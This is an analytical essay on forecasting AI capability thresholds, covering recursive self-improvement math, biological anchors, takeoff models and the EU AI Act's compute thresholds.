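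Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work of producing one. Even instant coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%, because the rest of the work, which includes deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready, would take as long as before. But much of the extra coding activity may have produced code that was never worth releasing, in which case coding's true share is different.

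In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its capability index. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Fable averaged 82% against that standard and Astra 65%. The O-ring model helps explain how a model can average so high without fully succeeding at any task. A research report that is sound in most respects but misses the main finding is worth less than 82% of a good one. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so a firm with a lower standard might already have found a use for them.

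These weak steps are all hard to check. Developers can easily reward a model for a program that passes its tests or a correct sum, but they have no such test for a good choice of question. Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR has started to test work that is harder to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research, and the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons kept growing exponentially on some tasks. But when models had to design new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models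 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Computers took decades to show up in the productivity statistics for a similar reason, and did so after firms had reorganised the steps around them. AI differs in that developers are trying to make it do the remaining steps too, whereas a faster calculator still couldn't do the rest of an accountant's job.

### When does AI research speed itself up?

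AI research is one job that AI might take over completely. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When better methods make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research, which then look for still better methods. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

Let *K* be all the research effort so far, *A* the efficiency of AI, and *r* the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. Since AI does the research, effort accumulates in proportion to efficiency:

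$$A \propto K^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} \propto A \propto K^{\,r}$$

Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, doublings speed up, and if it is below 1, they slow down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (*r*) | Time for a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
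|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 25 years |
| 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 3.3 years |

This is a threshold in the strict sense, like the point at which a reaction in uranium runs away, and it does not depend on the choice of score or passing mark. The runaway improvement cannot last indefinitely, since methods must eventually approach the best that the chips allow, and *r* may fall below 1 long before that.

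A thousandfold gain in ability could let AI take over the research steps that people still do. It would not by itself push *r* above 1, because *r* depends on how research responds to effort. Until AI takes over those steps, the weak-link formula applies. If people keep doing a tenth of the work at their old pace, research can go at most ten times faster, whatever *r* is.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough idea of *r* in one small area. Since May 2024, contributors have cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain, or about five doublings. If each 1% gain had taken 16 hours of work, the total would be about 5,600 hours. Another 5,600 hours at the same rate would double the total effort and bring five more doublings in speed, far more than the condition requires. But that assumes ideas have not become harder to find, and contributors usually try the easy ones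 first. The AI agents that METR tested on the same project ran into diminishing returns almost at once, so extra effort from them produced very little. A small model on a fixed task may also be a poor guide to frontier research.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes what METR found after examining the company's data for 11 weeks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't verify that figure because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version.

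METR ruled out extra computing power as the main cause of the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, but a doubling doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. AI that removed half of the work from each research project could produce such a change once, even with *r* well below 1. If *r* were above 1 and AI did all the work, the scores would keep rising faster and faster without any growth in chips or staff.

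In a follow-up report released in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The company warns that part of the rise may be due to researchers learning to hand over more suitable tasks.

At OpenAI, agents' success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. This helps to explain how they can complete nearly half of the tasks that take a person a morning, yet reach 80% only on tasks that take about a quarter of an hour. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 58% of those for analysis, 43% of those for work on research infrastructure and 25% of those to write the code that runs finished models for users.

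People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that the researchers behind GPT-6 Astra's pretraining credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, some researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced poor work that needed close checking.

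Even if agents learn to choose good ideas, they will still have to test them, and large experiments need many chips. In its September report, OpenAI called computing power a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Better methods can reduce the computing power some experiments need, but developers often have to test an idea at close to full scale to know whether it works at that scale. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So the number of agents that the chips could run as researchers grew faster than the computing power available for their experiments.

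## How can one estimate the chance that a threshold will be crossed?

Nobody knows where the thresholds for new abilities lie, but it is still possible to work out a rough probability that a thousandfold gain will reach one. The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the ability or use precisely enough that people could agree on whether it has arrived.
2. Choose a measure that rises as AI gets closer to it.
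3. Find the measure's present value and trend.
4. Estimate how many orders of magnitude separate the present value from the threshold.
5. Spread probability over the possible distances, and add up the part that lies within three orders of magnitude.
6. Decide in advance what observation would change the estimate.

### A worked example

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published most of the numbers needed to estimate this chance for one threshold, the full automation of programming. The group defines this threshold as the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

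The group's preferred measure is coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. In mid-2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the uplift at AI companies at 2 and the threshold at about 20. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the group subtracts 1 and follows what is left. Kokotajlo thought this remainder was doubling every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

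$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.2 \text{ doublings}, \quad\text{or}\quad \log_{10} 19 \approx 1.3 \text{ orders of magnitude}$$

At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months. At one every eighteen months, they would take a little over six years.

A thousandfold gain in this measure would go far past the threshold, but a thousandfold gain in effective compute might not reach it. At current best guesses, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or about a thousandfold in 21 months. On these figures, the threshold is three orders of magnitude away, so a thousandfold gain would only just reach it. If the guesses are as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 50%.

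Changing one guess at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Assumption changed | Time to the threshold | Distance in effective compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | 3.0 |
| Uplift is now 4 | 13 months | 1.9 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 months | 6.3 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 months | 3.5 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | 2.1 |

The estimate depends most on the present uplift, and people disagree about how large that is. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but they may overestimate how much their tools help. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part.

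Repeating the measurement would provide the most useful new evidence. Five months after Kokotajlo's estimate, the uplift should have risen from 2 to 3. If a careful study still found 2, the trend would have stalled and the threshold would be further away than the table suggests.

The group also tried two other measures, time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company, and got similar dates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the numbers for all three measures, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The model gave a 70% chance of automated programming by January 2030, but one of them thought it was too confident and lowered the figure to 60%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down.

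### How the assumed range decides the answer

Many abilities have no trend to extrapolate. If an AI has never designed a useful drug on its own, for example, a forecaster has no successes to plot and must assume a range for how far away the threshold is. The simplest assumption is that it is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next *R* orders of magnitude. A thousandfold gain is three orders of magnitude, so it would cross the threshold with probability 3/*R*.

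Another common choice is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, cut off at zero because AI does not yet have the ability. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the chance is

$$P = \frac{\Phi\left(\frac{3-\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}$$

With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, this is (0.252 − 0.048) / (1 − 0.048), or about 21%.

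| Assumed distance to the threshold, in orders of magnitude | Chance that a thousandfold gain crosses it |
|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 6 | 50% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 12 | 25% |
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 30 | 10% |
| Bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 3 | 41% |
| Bell curve, mean 5, standard deviation 3 | 21% |
| Bell curve, mean 5, standard deviation 1 | 2% |
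| Bell curve, mean 8, standard deviation 3 | 4% |

The thousandfold gain is the same in every row, so the estimates differ only because the assumed ranges differ. Two people who agree about everything AI has done so far can reasonably give estimates of 50% and 10%. The two rows with a mean of 5 also show that uncertainty can raise the estimate. Someone who is fairly sure that the threshold is five orders of magnitude away gives a thousandfold gain almost no chance of crossing it, while someone with the same best guess but less confidence gives it one chance in five.

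Evidence can narrow the range at both ends. If today's largest models fail completely at a task, even after people have tried hard to get them to do it, a very short distance to the threshold is less likely. For the upper end, a human brain already has most of the abilities in question, so the computation that went into producing one gives a rough idea of how much might be enough. Both limits are uncertain, because a better prompt may reveal that a model already had the ability, and a brain may owe its abilities to something other than computation. A forecaster who gives even odds that no amount of compute would produce the ability should halve every figure in the table.

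Advancing without crossing the threshold can raise or lower the chance of crossing it next, depending on where one assumed it might lie. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve orders of magnitude. The chance of crossing it in the first three is 25%. If AI advances three without crossing it, nine are left, so the chance for the next three rises to 33%. Now suppose instead that the range is equally likely to be three orders of magnitude or thirty. The chance for the first three is then 55%, but failure rules out the short range, so the chance for the next three falls to 11%.

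The answer also depends heavily on the first step, naming the ability. If five thresholds are each equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve orders of magnitude, independently of one another, a thousandfold gain has a 25% chance of crossing any particular one, but the chance of crossing at least one is 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 76%. With ten thresholds, it is 94%. Real thresholds are not independent, since one missing skill can hold back many uses, so the 76% and 94% figures are too high. Still, a person can consistently expect some new ability while doubting every specific prediction.

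### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to justify a range is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it.

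For the first part Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or anchors. The blogger Scott Alexander set them out in *Biological Anchors* (2022):

| Anchor | Training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does while growing up | 10<sup>24</sup> | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>30</sup> | 20% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10<sup>33</sup> | 30% |
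| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has information | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| A brain-sized network, feedback after years | 10<sup>36</sup> | 15% |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

A brain does perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and childhood lasts about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, which gives 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For evolution, Cotra multiplied 10<sup>16</sup> seconds by 10<sup>20</sup> animals alive at a time and 10<sup>5</sup> operations a second for each, assuming nearly all of them were nematode worms, which gives 10<sup>41</sup>. The three middle estimates for a brain-sized network differ because a model needs far more training when feedback on its performance takes years to arrive than when it is immediate.

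If each anchor were an exact figure, a thousandfold increase from GPT-3's 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would have reached only the first, giving a 5% chance. Cotra gave each anchor a wide spread and assumed that methods, chips and budgets would all improve. This produced a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### What went wrong with the forecast

By 2026 most people who follow the subject thought a date in the 2050s was much too late. Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and found that most of it had held up well. Developers had built the huge data centres Cotra expected, and progress had tracked effective compute.

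Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that it would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Alexander's figure for the actual gain was 200%, or a factor of 3. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with an expected 3.6-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress raises the expected growth to about 8.3-fold, which closes roughly three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

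Cotra had relied on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that nobody could directly optimise for a transformative system that did not exist yet. Even the study's rate, an improvement of about 68% a year, would have been too slow. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least attention.

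Small errors in a growth rate grow very large over time. The difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold growth a year is 0.36 orders of magnitude, which adds up to 5.4 orders of magnitude over fifteen years, far more than a thousandfold. If "a thousandfold improvement" means training compute alone, better methods add to that gain. Effective compute gains 4.7 orders of magnitude in fifteen years if methods improve 1.3-fold a year, and 10.2 if they improve 3-fold. If a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next twelve orders of magnitude, the chance of crossing it is 39% in the first case and 85% in the second.

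The standard way to catch such a mistake is a sensitivity analysis, in which one changes the inputs and sees how much the answer changes. Cotra published a spreadsheet for that purpose. Alexander tried it in 2022, changing the weights, the budgets and several rates at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of those changes made the median earlier and others made it later, so this was a poor test of any one input. Alexander later agreed with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that the report should have used ranges for the rates instead of single values.

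*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that the method itself is at fault, not just one number. Averaging several estimates helps when each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not when the process that produced them has become disconnected from the subject. The essay takes the nematodes as a sign that this had happened. It compares the report to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but also allows a 10% chance that aliens will arrive with new technology and a 10% chance of the Second Coming. Although the extremes cancel out, nobody would trust the 2.5% forecast.

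Alexander answers that the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that needs hours to days of feedback, gives nearly the same date by itself. That supports the average but doesn't establish whether the brain was a good guide. The essay also argues that Cotra missed a change of method, the arrival of reasoning models. Alexander considers that change too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. It matters more over three orders of magnitude, since a method worth a tenfold increase in compute would provide one of the three.

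### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo had pointed out another weakness in Cotra's forecast in 2021. Her median estimate of the computation required was about 10<sup>35</sup> operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 took. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he asked readers to imagine that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016 and to estimate the chance that transformative AI would have appeared by the end of 2020. Someone who accepts Cotra's median should put that chance at 50%, but Kokotajlo put it at 90%.

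He reached that figure by describing five projects that researchers could have attempted. One was a game-playing system the size of a human brain, trained on all 30,000 games in an online store. Another was a language model with about a million times as many parameters as GPT-3, with copies working together in large teams. The others were a simulation of evolution, automated engineering design, and a simulated brain whose details a search program would adjust until it worked. He could not think of a plausible way for all five to fail.

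In a review posted below the essay, one reader praised the question but found the projects unconvincing because they describe the amount of compute used but not the results. The objection is fair, since a simulation with a million times more detail could still simulate the wrong thing. After hearing such arguments, Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80%. He estimates that raising the probability from 50% to 80% moves Cotra's median date about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

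If the probability is spread evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude, and assuming methods stay as they were in 2020, a thousandfold gain has a 12.5% chance of being enough on Cotra's view, 20% on Kokotajlo's revised view and 22.5% on his original one. Kokotajlo wrote that he could have made much the same point with six orders of magnitude, but that three would have been too few.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

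Both of those estimates measure the distance to transformative AI from a model that could do very little. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts from AI that is already useful. It estimates the distance between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

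He supported the range with several weak pieces of evidence. One was that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 felt to him like about half of the gap. He took that step to be a 300-fold increase in compute, which makes the whole gap about five orders of magnitude. Others put the same step at 70-fold, which would make the gap 3.7 orders of magnitude.

Data on human brains suggest a smaller gap. In the data Davidson used, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 such steps, or 120 points, which Davidson thought was enough to separate a system that can do some jobs from one that can do nearly all. A model ten times as large might take 100 times as much compute to train, so the gap would be two orders of magnitude. He called this extrapolation heroic, and it does go far beyond the data, because no human brain is ten times the size of another. But if the hardest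 tasks require training with feedback that takes months to arrive, the gap would exceed five orders of magnitude.

If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere from one to eight factors of ten, a thousandfold gain, which is three factors of ten, has a 2/7 (29%) chance of covering it. When Davidson ran his full model many times with different inputs, the median gap was 3.3 factors of ten, which puts the chance a little under one half. These figures apply only after AI can do the first 20% of tasks, and in 2023 Davidson estimated that it could do less than 1%.

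In Davidson's model, effective compute grows by the four orders of magnitude needed to cross the gap in about three years at the median, because AI helps with the research and companies spend much more on training as the gains become obvious. If effective compute grew only a thousandfold in fifteen years, the same growth would take twenty years. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though it has no sudden jumps in height.

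### Who has to prove what

People who find these estimates too speculative often conclude that they should expect no great change until someone proves otherwise. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once reasoned this way. In a 2009 podcast, he said that he knew of nothing to rule out superhuman AI but that it might take thousands of years, since his uncertainty was "in the exponent". In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he regretted having placed the burden of proof only on those who predicted a dramatic change, and not on those who predicted none.

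To take his phrase literally, suppose the time until human-level AI could be anything from one year to 10,000, and each tenfold range (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, and so on) is equally likely. The chance that it arrives within fifteen years is then log<sub>10</sub>(15)/4, or about 29%. A person with that much uncertainty should have taken the possibility seriously, even though "it could take thousands of years" sounds like a reason to ignore it.

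Aaronson does not think he could have predicted from any principle in 2009 that larger neural networks would work so well, and he says the few who did expect it had made other predictions with absurd precision. He concludes only that ignorance is not a reason to assume that everything will stay the same. Alexander calls that assumption the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. A change may come later than forecast, but it may equally come sooner, as it did with Cotra's forecast.

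The opposite mistake is to assume that every rising trend leads to a threshold. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander imagines a Victorian scientist who wants to know when ships will travel through space. The scientist reasons that the moon already travels through space and that ships have been getting larger since the first kayaks, and so predicts that ships will reach space in the year they become as big as the moon. The *Great Eastern* was about 690 feet long and the moon is about 2,160 miles across, a gap of 4.2 orders of magnitude. But a ship's length has nothing to do with whether it can leave the Earth, so spreading probability over that gap would be meaningless.

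I think both sides need to give reasons. Someone who expects a thousandfold gain to change nothing is claiming that the threshold almost certainly lies more than three orders of magnitude away, and needs to justify that as much as someone who is certain it lies closer. Both also have to show how the measure relates to the ability, which the Victorian scientist fails to do.

### When the law picks a number

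Lawmakers deciding which companies must follow a rule have to choose a specific threshold rather than spread probability over a range. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Both use training computation as a proxy for a change in what a model can do.

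Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that under EU law, a model can count as general-purpose from 10<sup>23</sup> operations. If it does, its developer must document it and respect copyright. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the developer must also assess risks, test for dangerous abilities, protect the model from theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Meta's Llama 3 405B, at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is over this higher threshold.

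Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that none of the policies justifies setting its threshold where it does rather than higher or lower. Choosing a threshold well would require knowing which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of predicting that. The relationship between scale and ability also keeps changing. For example, Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it reasons about an answer, and the rules are loose enough that developers can count operations in whatever way suits them.

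Algorithmic progress makes any fixed compute threshold less meaningful each year. If methods improve 10-fold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations with only 10<sup>23</sup> two years later. The new model would be about as capable as one the law had treated as a systemic risk, but its compute would put it at the bottom of the general-purpose range. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the same 100-fold reduction takes a little over four years.

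Hooker recommends an index that combines compute with other measures of risk, and a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed top percentage of the models released each year. But if all models became dangerous, this threshold would still cover only that top percentage.

The best defence of the legal thresholds is that they serve only as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, when there is no model to test, and without any agreement about what intelligence is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, proposes that developers notify the regulator when they commit the resources for pretraining. Under the law, a model above the threshold is only "presumed" to pose the risk, so a company can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a model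 below the threshold. Erben and colleagues accept that the number will go out of date and want regulators to review it regularly.

Used this way, the threshold only has to catch most of the models worth examining without catching too many others. It does not have to mark the point where models change in kind. Hooker's examples still matter, because a filter based only on training compute will miss a small model with dangerous abilities. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the research centre, proposes adding a measure of how widely people use a model, because the same bias can do much more harm in a widely used system than in a rarely used one.

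The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million. Many large developers have signed a voluntary code that helps them show compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that Meta has not signed it and that X signed only its safety and security chapter.

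The tests behind the filter are less settled. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. That month, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures.
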